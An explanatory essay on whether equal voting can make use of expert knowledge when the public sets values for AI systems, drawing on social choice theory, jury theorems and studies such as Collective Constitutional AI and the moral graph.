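# Equal votes and expert knowledge in democratic methods for setting values

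## What the trade-off is and where it comes from

Democratic procedures for choosing shared values usually give every participant the same say. On many questions some participants understand much more than the rest, but their votes count no more. Choosing experts in advance, or giving them more votes, would change that, but the people left with less say may ask why they should accept the result. Political philosophers have argued about this conflict since antiquity, and it has come up again among researchers who ask the public which values an AI system should follow.

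Suppose 1,000 people have to decide which value should guide an AI assistant's reply to someone who is considering an abortion. Some want the assistant to help her make her own choice without pushing an agenda. Others want it to help her find people in her life with more experience. Sixty of the 1,000 have faced the choice themselves and may know things the other 940 don't, such as which advice helped and which only added pressure. If everyone has one vote, these 60 hold 6 per cent of the total. Even if they all back the same value, it wins a two-way vote only if at least 441 of the others (about 47 per cent) back it too.

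The example simplifies a real study. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what an assistant should consider when it answers a contentious question. Participants could pick one of three questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model searched the transcripts and found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. Those conversations produced 20 distinct values. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22 per cent of these conversations. People with first-hand experience evidently disagreed, so the example is generous in assuming that all 60 would vote the same way.

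### The 2024 statement

Klingefjord and his co-authors wanted what they call an alignment target, a data structure that developers can turn into an objective for training a model. It had to be scalable, meaning that adding participants should make its values wiser, more precise and relevant to more situations. Their concern was partly practical, since AI companies would not use the result if mass participation made it worse. They write that democratic mechanisms often face a trade-off here, because the most egalitarian ones "cannot embrace expert knowledge, but regress towards the opinion of the mean". They add in a footnote that a larger electorate gives a less detailed picture of what people want, so the largest votes tend to offer the fewest options.

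The whole statement takes up one paragraph and a footnote, and Klingefjord and colleagues give no data for it there. It contains six claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others:

1. Equal voting settles near average opinion, so what the best-informed participants know has little effect.
2. Votes with many participants offer few options, and somebody has written those options beforehand.
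3. The apparent remedies are to let only pre-selected experts decide, to give people with credentials more weight, or to have pre-selected experts brief everyone before the vote.
4. These remedies are undemocratic.
5. They also stop a group from recognising expertise that nobody had noticed before the process began.
6. The trade-off is not fundamental, because another kind of mechanism avoids it.

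The paper does not assert all six itself. It attributes the list of remedies, and the idea that any use of expertise must narrow the pool undemocratically, to someone who thinks the trade-off is unavoidable. The paper objects that the remedies shut out new expertise and are unnecessary. Its examples of pre-selection are a method by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang that grounds AI judgments in past cases, and one by Andrew Konya and colleagues that develops policy through collective dialogues.

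"Narrowing the pool" describes some of the remedies better than others. Pre-selection removes people from the decision. Credential weighting keeps everyone in but shrinks most people's share of the vote. If each of the 60 had ten votes, they would hold 600 of 1,540, or 39 per cent. Expert briefings keep all votes equal and change only what voters read beforehand. Someone could reasonably object to the first two remedies and accept the briefings, particularly if the experts disagree with each other in front of the voters.

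The word "mean" is also imprecise. Elsewhere, the same paper says that a vote on values would select the most popular value, and it treats averaging as a separate method that works on numerical representations of values. The most popular value may be far from the average one. The paper objects to both methods. It argues that values depend on context and that people revise their values as they learn, so a method that picks popular or average values discards what people have learned about particular situations.

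The point about average opinion also doesn't depend on the point about few options. The 60 could still be outvoted on a ballot with 20 options, and a ballot with only two could serve them well if they had written both.

The paper denies that the trade-off is fundamental by pointing to a type of mechanism that social choice theorists have studied less, in which a large group works on one shared structure and ultimately approves it, as Wikipedia contributors do. The paper also proposes a mechanism of this type, so there is good reason to test the trade-off separately from the proposed solution. The paper could be right about the faults of equal voting and wrong about the solution, or the reverse.

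### Mechanisms, competence and legitimacy

A mechanism is a fixed procedure, such as an election or an auction, that turns what many participants say into one collective result. Social choice theory studies mechanisms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social Choice Theory*, Christian List describes the field as a cluster of models and results about how individual inputs, such as votes or judgments, combine into collective outputs. He writes that Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in the eighteenth century, and that it took off in the twentieth with Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black.

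In equal voting, every participant's ballot counts the same. Formally, the voting rule f is anonymous, meaning that f(x₁, …, xₙ) stays the same however the ballots x₁, …, xₙ are reordered, so two people could swap ballots without changing the result. Anonymous rules, including majority voting, therefore cannot give the 60 extra weight, because they take no account of which ballots are theirs. But anonymity restricts only how ballots are counted. The 60 can still try to persuade others before the vote, and anonymity does not limit how much information a ballot may carry.

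Competence is the probability that a participant picks the better of two options, which assumes that one of them is better. That assumption is easy to meet when people vote on a fact. If the 1,000 had to say whether most women in this situation have already talked to a friend, a good survey could later show who was right. But whether the assistant should put the woman's own decision first or send her to people she trusts is a question of values, which a survey can't settle. In practice, questions of fact and value get mixed up. Someone who favours sending her to trusted people may be relying on a belief about how such people usually react, and the 60 may have evidence on that.

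Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes the same distinction between facts and values. He argues that nobody can work out what people ought to do from studying what they do or believe alone, because they could be mistaken. Training an AI system on a moral expert does not solve this problem, because somebody still has to decide who the expert is. He concludes that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to identify the true ones.

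If no value is better than another, competence has no meaning in votes on values, and the 60 can claim a larger stake in the answer but no better knowledge of it. If some values are better, expertise is possible, but it doesn't follow that experts should decide. Some defenders of democracy argue that inclusive processes are good at finding out what is right. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) calls this the epistemic justification and points out that its supporters still have to show its assumptions hold for AI.

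A decision is legitimate when its standing gives the people subject to it reason to accept it. Legitimacy differs from felt fairness, which surveys can measure, because people can feel that a decision was fair even when the process was rigged. Klingefjord and colleagues, following earlier political theorists, divide legitimacy into two parts. Input legitimacy concerns whether the right people took part and whether the process counted their contributions properly. Output legitimacy concerns whether the results compare well with those of other processes and look like good compromises. These two definitions refer largely to what participants believe, so they are closer to felt fairness than the definition above is.

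*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that even a crude vote makes people's equality concrete and transparent, which AI tools that infer what the public wants cannot do. But voting does not guarantee good norms. Majorities have endorsed discriminatory ones, as *Position* (2026) notes in distinguishing the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces. Conversely, a panel of the 60 might choose an excellent value and still leave the other 940 with no reason to accept its authority.

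### Earlier versions of the problem

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship whose owner is big and strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of seafaring. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, although none of them has learned how, and they dismiss the one true navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato is attacking the assumption that steering takes no special knowledge. The comparison is persuasive about navigation, where a wreck shows who was wrong, but weaker about the choice of destination, since passengers can disagree about where to go without any of them being wrong about navigation.

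The political scientist Robert Dahl raised a different conflict in *A Democratic Dilemma: System Effectiveness versus Citizen Participation* (Political Science Quarterly, 1994). According to Dayican, Denters and van der Kolk, opposition in 1992 to the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, had led him to ask how democracy could survive at that scale. Each citizen can influence decisions in a small political unit, but the unit can do little about problems that cross its borders. A large unit can do more, but each citizen has less influence in it. In *On Democracy* (1998), Dahl lists defence, trade, health and crime among the matters that have exposed the limits of small self-governing units, and observes that political and bureaucratic elites settle the European Union's crucial decisions by bargaining. He also recommended giving citizens real control over smaller matters that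 affect their daily lives.

Dahl's dilemma only partly resembles the 2024 trade-off. For Dahl, a larger political system is more effective but gives citizens less influence, while for Klingefjord and colleagues, size makes the result of a vote worse. Both worry that an equal say can conflict with a good outcome. Dahl addresses expertise directly in the 1998 book, where he asks whether any members of an association are so definitely better qualified that they should have complete and final authority over it. If not, he suggests, the members must regard one another as political equals. This sets a high standard for experts, and it leaves open what to do about people who know somewhat more than others on one question.

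Zürn (1998), in *Democratic Governance Beyond the Nation State?*, disputes that Dahl's dilemma is real. His example is the British and German decisions in the 1960s and 1970s not to adopt certain environmental protections. Lakes in Scandinavia turned acid and fish died, but Swedish fishermen had no part in the decisions. Zürn argues that an international institution that included the people affected could improve both participation and results, though he concedes that existing ones fall well short of democratic standards. As in the 2024 denial, the argument is that the conflict looks unavoidable only if one considers just the familiar institutions.

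The political scientist James Fishkin works with three principles instead of two. In his "trilemma", Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, argues that familiar institutions can achieve any two of political equality, deliberation and mass participation, but routinely fail at the remaining one:

| What an institution combines | Typical form | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
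| Equality and participation | A mass vote | Deliberation, because one voter among millions has little reason to study the issue |
| Equality and deliberation | A random sample that meets to discuss | Participation, because most people are not in the sample |
| Deliberation and participation | Open public meetings | Equality, because the people who turn up are unrepresentative |

Deliberation can change people's answers a great deal. In 2011 the Japanese government was considering a move to individual pension funds. Fishkin reports that support in a random sample fell from 69 to 29 per cent after a weekend of balanced information and small-group discussion, once participants had thought about carrying the investment risk themselves.

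Fishkin's diagnosis of mass voting also differs from the 2024 one. He thinks most voters never acquire the relevant knowledge, because a single vote gives them no reason to. In the abortion example, 60 of the 1,000 people already have the knowledge, but counting all votes equally dilutes its effect. Time and discussion would help with Fishkin's problem, but they would help with dilution only if some of the 60 take part in the discussion and others listen to them. A discussion group of twelve drawn at random from the 1,000 has about a 47 per cent chance of including none of them.

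Like Zürn, Fishkin thinks people can escape the conflict he describes. In 2004 he and Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to deliberate in local gatherings of about 500, split into small groups. Moving it online would cut the cost, and Fishkin sees lack of political will as the only remaining obstacle. That obstacle is large, and the plan had still not been carried out when he wrote the essay.

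### Four positions

Some philosophers, such as John Stuart Mill and Jason Brennan, would give people with more knowledge more power over the decision, either by choosing experts or by giving them extra votes. Defenders of equal influence hold that every participant should have the same say, regardless of how much they know. Others would have the public decide what to aim for and experts work out how to achieve it. Klingefjord and colleagues want expertise to emerge from open participation, without anyone naming the experts beforehand. To do this, they use a moral graph, a network whose arrows record which values participants judged wiser than others in a given situation.

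## How equal voting pulls results towards average opinion

The word "regresses", in the claim that equal voting regresses towards the mean, comes from statistics, where it has a narrower meaning. In the 1880s the English scientist Francis Galton found that very tall parents tend to have children who are tall, but less so than their parents. The same happens whenever two measurements are related but not perfectly, because an extreme first result is usually partly due to chance. For example, a student who comes top in one exam will probably do a little worse in the next.

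Klingefjord and colleagues use the word loosely, to mean that many equal ballots outweigh a few, whichever group knows more. Voting involves no second measurement, and they don't suggest that the 60 people who had faced an abortion decision hold their views by chance.

### How strong the pull is

Suppose the 1,000 participants say on a scale from 0 to 10 how the assistant should reply. At 0 it would send the woman straight to people with more life experience, and at 10 it would leave the choice entirely to her. The 940 people without first-hand experience give an average answer of 4, and all 60 of those with it answer 9. The mean is then

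(940 × 4 + 60 × 9) / 1,000 = 4.3.

The 60 are 5 points above the average of the others and raise the result by 0.3. A group moves the mean by its share of the participants times its distance from the average of the rest, which here is 0.06 × 5.

The median is the answer with equal numbers of people on either side of it, and how far the 60 can move it depends on the other answers. If all 940 answered 4, the median would be 4 with or without the 60. If the 940 were spread evenly from 0 to 8, each point of the scale would hold about 117.5 of them. The 500th person from the bottom would then be at about 4.26, compared with a median of 4.0 without the 60.

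If the 60 moved from 9 to 10, the mean would rise to 4.36 but the median would not change. Galton saw this as an advantage of the median. His biographer Karl Pearson, in *Statistical Investigations*, quotes his complaint that the average gives voting power to "cranks" in proportion to their crankiness. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that averaging also rewards exaggeration, since anyone who finds the result too low can raise it by reporting a higher answer than they believe. On a single question, the median removes that incentive. But it treats experts the same way as cranks, so someone at 9 has no more effect on it than someone at 5.

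Elections can lead to the median too. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a two-way majority vote if the options lie along a line and voters have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. This result is called the median voter theorem. In a vote between the median and any higher option, the median voter and everyone below prefer the median, and together they are a majority. The same argument works against any lower option. In the example, if everyone votes for the closer option, a proposal at 9 loses to one at 4.26 by about 779 votes to 221.

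The theorem is limited when applied to values because options can vary in several ways at once, and then there may be no option that beats all the others. Replies to the woman, for example, could differ in how much they respect her autonomy, her faith and her family. Some equal votes also select an option far from the middle. Suppose 40 per cent of voters favour 1, 25 per cent favour 5 and 35 per cent favour 9. The median is 5 and the mean is 4.8, but a plurality vote, in which the option with the most first choices wins, selects 1. The claim that equal voting pulls results towards average opinion therefore holds for means, medians and two-way votes along a line, but not for equal voting in general.

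This pull is not necessarily a fault. Dietrich and List note that the median minimises the total distance between the result and the individual answers, while the mean minimises the total of the squared distances. The median does this because raising a result slightly brings it closer to everyone above it and further from everyone below, so the total distance falls as long as more people are above than below. In the example, participants are on average 2.2 points away from a result at the median and 4.7 points away from a result at 9, so imposing 9 would need a justification. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that averages and medians give only "the fat middle of wisdom", but this complaint provides a justification only if some values are wiser than others.

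Klingefjord and colleagues were partly worried about the size of the vote, but a larger vote dilutes expertise only when the number of experts is fixed. Suppose all 60 people with relevant experience have already joined, and the organisers then recruit from the rest of the public until there are 10,000 participants. The 60 now move the mean only to 4.03. If the organisers instead draw 10,000 people at random from the same population, about 600 will have the experience, and the mean stays at 4.3. This still falls short of what Klingefjord and colleagues want, which is for results to improve as more people take part.

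### Averaging in the Moral Machine proposal

One early proposal for AI ethics was to average people's moral preferences. The Moral Machine was an online study in which millions of people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident with a self-driving car, for instance killing several young passengers or two elderly pedestrians. In 2018 Noothigattu and colleagues proposed using these choices to infer a preference vector for each participant, a list of the weights the person gives to each feature of an outcome. They would then average these vectors into one for the whole population. The car would use the averaged vector to score both outcomes and choose the higher-scoring one.

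Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what this method does to a minority. Their model has two groups, each of them united, and the minority makes up a share α of the population. Only the direction of a vector affects the choice, so the angle θ between the two groups' vectors measures how much they disagree. The averaged vector lies at a small angle φ from the majority's, where

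tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ),

and the minority gets its way in a fraction φ/θ of the cases on which the groups disagree. This fraction is always smaller than α. A minority of 6 per cent whose vector is at right angles to the majority's wins about 4 per cent of the disputed cases. At 150 degrees it wins only about 1.3 per cent, so the minority has least influence where it disagrees most.

The result gets worse for the minority if people report their preferences strategically. The majority can choose a report that puts the average exactly on its own true vector, whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case in any stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group gains by changing its report. For a minority of 6 per cent, such an outcome exists unless the two groups are almost exactly opposed.

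Feffer and colleagues also considered replacements for averaging. Taking the median of each number in the vectors is harsher on the minority, because the majority wins every disputed case even when everyone is truthful. Random dictatorship, which adopts the preferences of one participant picked by lot, gives the minority exactly its share of influence on average and gives nobody a reason to lie. But few people would want to settle the ethics of self-driving cars by lottery, and Feffer and colleagues emphasize debate between the groups rather than a better formula. Their purely mathematical analysis shows how little influence averaging leaves a small group, whether its members are experts or bigots.

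### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known mathematical defence of equal voting starts from the same pull towards the average but reaches the opposite conclusion. In 1785 Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states his assumptions in modern form. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The votes are also independent, so whether one voter is right doesn't affect the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches one.

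The majority's accuracy rises quickly with the size of the group. If each voter is right 52 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 66 per cent of the time, a majority of 1,001 about 90 per cent, and a majority of 10,001 almost always. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles close to 52 per cent as the group grows, which is enough to win. The group's result does approach an average, but it is the average competence of the voters, which needs to be only slightly above 50 per cent for a large group to be reliable.

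A majority can be right even when most voters know nothing, provided their errors are random. Suppose the abortion question had a correct answer, all 60 people with experience knew it, and the other 940 tossed coins. The majority would be right about 97 per cent of the time, because the random votes would largely cancel out, averaging 470 for each side, while all 60 informed votes would go to the correct side. The correct side would fail to win a majority only if it received 440 or fewer of the random votes.

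This depends heavily on the coins being fair, because a small informed minority can outweigh random guesses by everyone else but not a modest tendency to get the answer wrong. If the 940 are right only 45 per cent of the time, they contribute 423 correct votes on average, but the 60 need 441 from them to form a majority. The majority is then right only about 13 per cent of the time. A group of 1,000 would need about 91 informed voters to break even, since 91 + 0.45 × 909 is roughly 500.

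A larger group magnifies whichever tendency holds. The table shows how often the majority is right when 6 per cent of the voters always know the answer:

| Size of the group | The rest toss coins | The rest are right 45 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 1,000 | 97 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 10,000 | over 99.9 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

In these figures, the informed share is constant. If only 60 of the 10,000 knew the answer and the rest tossed coins, the majority would be right about 72 per cent of the time, down from 97 per cent in the group of 1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, larger groups can do worse if the newcomers are less competent than the existing members, but the advantage of size returns if each larger group is a fresh anonymous draw from the same population.

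*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* observes that anyone who favours rule by experts can also use the theorem, by applying it to a vote among experts only. If 61 experts are each independently right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. That is much more reliable than a majority of 1,001 people who are each right 52 per cent of the time. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer many voters to few only when their competence is similar. When it differs, giving better-informed voters extra weight could help, if somebody could identify them. All of this assumes that there is a correct answer, which questions of value may not have.

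Dietrich and List extend the theorem from yes/no questions to scales. Their version requires each participant to have a less than 50% chance of guessing too high and a less than 50% chance of guessing too low. The median then approaches the true value as the group grows, even if hardly anyone guesses it exactly. They call the assumptions behind this result "very unrealistic", mainly because people's errors have common causes.

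### Random and shared errors

Many explanations of successful crowds rely on errors cancelling. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) states that if individual estimates scatter evenly around the truth, combining them cancels the errors. Errors with a shared source do not scatter evenly. In the earlier example of 60 informed voters and 940 others, news coverage might influence all of the 940. If the coverage is accurate half the time and misleading the other half, and each of them is right 55 per cent of the time when it is accurate and 45 per cent when it is misleading, then on average they are no better or worse than coins. But the majority is now right only about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent with real coins.

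A secret ballot doesn't prevent this. It stops one vote from influencing another, but voters who never meet can still have read the same reports and learned the same concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a resulting dilemma for jury theorems. One can restore independence by considering only cases in which all the common influences are the same. But in some of those cases the evidence will be misleading, and most voters are likely to be wrong.

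A more modest theorem avoids the dilemma. It assumes only that voters tend to be competent, meaning that situations in which they are right 60 per cent of the time, for example, are at least as common as those in which they are right 40 per cent of the time. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability does not approach certainty. For very large groups, it equals the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe large crowds as "fallible but better than small groups". They add that deliberation and education matter in the revised theorem, whereas in Condorcet's version a big enough crowd succeeds without them.

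How far actual people share the same errors is an empirical question. The most famous evidence comes from a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906, where about 800 people paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) studied the 787 legible cards. He took the median as the result that fits "one vote one value", because a majority would reject any other estimate as too high or too low. Galton reported a median of 1,207 lb and an actual weight of 1,198 lb. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) checked these figures against Galton's worksheets and found small copying errors. The median guess was 1,208 lb, and the mean guess was 1,197 lb, the same as the ox's actual weight.

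The ox-weighing contest shows less about voting than its fame suggests, because a bias that shifts an estimate by 11 lb can decide a yes/no vote. By the corrected figures, 434 people guessed too high and 352 too low. If the organisers had asked only whether the ox weighed more than 1,200 lb, and people had voted in line with their guesses, the majority would have wrongly said yes.

It is also unclear who was guessing. F. H. Perry-Coste wrote to *Nature* that most people who enter such competitions are butchers, farmers and others who work with cattle, so Galton had measured the opinion of experts, not of the general public. Galton replied in *Ballot Box* (1907) that there were too many competitors, and too many wild guesses, for most of them to be experts. But he conceded that he had no facts to test this, and suggested that future cards ask for the competitor's occupation.

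*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) argues that much of the evidence for wise crowds is anecdotes like this one. It also notes that the median does better than half the crowd by arithmetic alone. If the truth lies above the median, every guess below the median is further off, and the reverse holds if it lies below. Crowds should therefore have to beat a stronger benchmark than their own typical member, such as the winner of a forecasting contest.

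Evidence from politics points towards shared errors. The political scientist Scott Althaus asked what Americans would say in surveys if they all knew as much about politics as the best-informed respondents. He estimated how opinions vary with political knowledge among people of similar age, income, education and other traits, then used this to predict each respondent's fully informed answers. *The Structure and Causes of Information Effects* (Althaus, 2010) reports significant differences between these simulated opinions and the real ones. Althaus attributes them to the public's low level of political knowledge and to the uneven spread of that knowledge across social groups. Real opinion was more progressive than simulated opinion on some policy questions from 1988 and 1992, and more conservative on others.

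Some of these differences don't count against equal voting. If 60 people know the answer and 940 vote by coin toss, the correct side gets about 53 per cent of the vote. It would get 100 per cent if everyone were informed, but it wins either way. Ignorance changes the outcome of a two-way vote only when it moves opinion past 50 per cent, so the number of questions on which the majority switches sides matters more than the average size of the shift.

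The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' errors about economics run in the same direction and therefore do not cancel out. He compared the answers of the American public and of professional economists in a 1996 survey about the economy. The public was much more worried about foreign trade and about technology destroying jobs, and the gap remained when he allowed for differences in income, job security and political ideology.

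The political scientist Arthur Lupia has argued that the factual quizzes used to measure political knowledge often cover things voters don't need to know to choose well. People who do well on them may also differ from otherwise similar people in ways no survey recorded, so giving everyone else the same knowledge might not give them the same opinions. Economists can share mistakes too, and deciding whether trade is good for the country involves judgments about whose losses matter. Both Althaus and Caplan had to decide who counts as informed before they could measure how far everyone else was from being right. Weighing an ox eventually shows whose guesses were close, but for the reply to the woman considering an abortion, someone would first have to show that the 60 are the right people to compare the others with.

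## Why votes with many participants offer few options

The second complaint against equal voting, which Klingefjord and colleagues make in their footnote, is that "the larger the number of voters, the less detailed a map" anyone can make of what people want. Large votes do often have few options on the ballot. For example, the 2016 referendum on whether the United Kingdom should stay in the European Union offered two options to more than 33 million voters.

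But the size of the electorate did not limit that ballot to two options. The 33 million voters could have chosen among three, and a vote by only a hundred people on the same two would have revealed less about British opinion. If large votes usually offer few options, the cause must be something else that tends to come with size.

### Options written in advance

Organisers of an ordinary vote write the options before anyone votes, because they can count ballots only if everyone answers the same question. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a referendum in which voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break, even if a compromise would have had much more support. In most methods that train language models on human judgments, people likewise choose among a few existing replies, according to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing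 with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024).

OpenAI did this on a larger scale in August 2025, when it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four prepared replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which the company had selected because people might disagree about the best reply (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time.

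This figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI concedes that the Spec can be read in several ways. It also covers only replies that OpenAI had prepared. Participants who thought all four replies were bad still had to rank them, and could object only in writing.

Participants also explained their rankings in writing and added their own criteria for a good reply. OpenAI tried two ways of turning this material into changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for disagreements, proposed changes and tested whether they brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for instance that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI expects this kind of review to work badly as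 the number of participants grows. In this case a larger exercise does lose detail, because too few people are available to read the answers.

### How much each person can judge

Participants can also write the options themselves. On Polis, an online platform that several governments have used, people submit short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The ballot can then become too long for anyone to finish. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in a Taiwanese debate on Polis about ride-sharing rules submitted 197 comments but voted on an average of only 10.57 each, or about 5 per cent.

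In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used a modified version of Polis to ask Americans how a chatbot should behave. They turned the result into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to compare possible replies during training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a sample of 1,002 adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, although dividing the total by 1,002 gives 38.

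The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, which the model could not do. That left 275 statements, so even with an open ballot the organisers had a large say in what was on it. If all the votes had gone to these 275, each would have received about 139 on average, enough for a rough estimate of its support.

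Participants cast far too few votes to show which statements people would put first. The 275 statements form 275 × 274 / 2 = 37,675 pairs. If participants had cast the same number of votes on pairs, each pair would have received about one. Comparing pairs matters because someone can agree that an AI should be honest and that it should be kind without revealing which should take priority when the two conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

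The organisers would have needed about 137,000 people, 137 times as many as took part, to give every pair 139 comparisons. So for a list of fixed length, a larger vote makes a more detailed map possible, which is the opposite of the claim in the footnote.

The footnote's point is stronger if the list of statements grows with the number of voters. With ten times as many people and ten times as many statements, each statement would still get 139 votes, but there would be nearly 3.8 million pairs and only about one comparison for every ten pairs. In practice the list would probably grow more slowly, because participants repeat each other.

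Halpern and colleagues show that a platform can make much better use of limited attention. They want a shortlist of k comments to represent voters in a minimal sense. If a group of at least 1/k of the voters all approve of the same comment, at least one voter in that group should approve of something on the shortlist. A list of the most popular comments can fail this test, since 51 per cent of voters could fill it with their favourites and leave the other 49 per cent with nothing they approve of.

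If the organisers decide in advance which comments each voter will see, then for some shortlist lengths the number of voters needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. Doubling the number of comments would then require about 2,000 times as many voters. If the platform instead uses earlier votes to choose what each new voter sees, the number needed grows only slightly faster than the number of comments, but early voters influence which comments later voters get to judge.

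Some platforms also estimate the missing votes from those of similar people. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, cite a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 per cent for Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding. These estimates are probably least reliable for people with unusual experience, because few other participants resemble them.

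### Why two options are easier than three

Organisers also have a mathematical reason to prefer two options. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

1. It gives a result for every possible set of ballots, though the result may be a tie.
2. It is anonymous, like all equal voting.
3. It is neutral, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
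4. It is positively responsive, so if an option is tied or winning and one voter moves towards it, it wins outright.

The proof starts with the case where equal numbers support each option. Anonymity and neutrality force a tie here, because switching every vote leaves the totals unchanged. One more supporter for either option must then break the tie in its favor, and further supporters can't undo the win. Anyone who accepts the four conditions must therefore accept majority rule.

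This agreement disappears with three options. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Suppose the options are three ways of replying to the woman considering an abortion: leaving the choice to her (A), sending her to people she trusts (B) or setting out the medical facts (C).

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
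| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. This is a majority cycle, in which every option loses to another. Three respectable voting rules produce three different winners. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, so A wins. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, so B wins. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so C wins.

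No voting rule can remove the difficulty entirely. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, Arrow proved that a rule for ranking three or more options must be a dictatorship if it meets three plausible conditions. The conditions are that the rule produces a consistent ranking from any set of ballots, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options based only on how voters rank those two.

The risk of a majority cycle, in which each option loses to another, comes almost entirely from the number of options. If every ranking is equally likely, a vote among three options produces a cycle about 6 per cent of the time with three voters and about 9 per cent of the time with a very large electorate. With ten options and a very large electorate, almost half the time no option beats all the others. Real preferences are less random than this, and cycles can't occur if preferences are single-peaked.

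A two-option ballot doesn't solve the problem either, since it only hides the cycle. In the example, whoever chooses the two replies on the ballot can make any of the three win.

### Why broad agreement favours vague wording

A vote on many statements can still produce vague results if organisers keep only the statements that everyone likes. Huang and colleagues wanted to prevent the majority from dictating the constitution, so they did not rank statements by total votes. Software first sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, with about 65 per cent in one and 35 per cent in the other. The researchers then gave each statement s a score for group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with it:

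GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

With more groups, the product has more factors. Ranking statements by support across opposed groups is known as bridging.

The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723. If 95 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second agree that the AI should "be good", the statement scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and passes. If 95 per cent of the first group but 40 per cent of the second support a precise statement about abortion advice, it scores 0.38 and fails, although about three quarters of all participants support it. Even a statement with 85 per cent support in both groups narrowly fails, at 0.7225.

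The researchers chose the cutoff of 0.723 to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, rather than deriving it from a theory of consensus. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they went down the ranking of the public's statements until they had the same number. They did this partly because they expected training to work better with a list of similar length.

The resulting constitution has 75 principles. Some have almost no content, such as those under which the model should prefer the reply with "the most good qualities", or the one that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". Others are specific, including one about accessibility for people with disabilities and one about resisting users who pretend that the rules don't apply. Two of the statements that failed because the groups did not agree on them were very general. One put the common good above individual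 rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as starting examples.

The filter therefore selects statements that people agree on, which can be precise as well as vague. It tends to remove clear positions on contested questions, where a model most needs guidance. Klingefjord and colleagues are right that many of the principles are vague, but some of their evidence is wrong. They list the comment that the AI should not give advice as a shared value from this project, although Huang and colleagues rejected it for low support.

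*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, also observes that diverse groups typically agree more easily on "anodyne or abstract statements" than on concrete ones, and calls for automated measures of concreteness. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that Delphi panels, in which a small group of experts answers questions over several rounds to reach a consensus, can also drift towards general statements that omit the experts' caveats.

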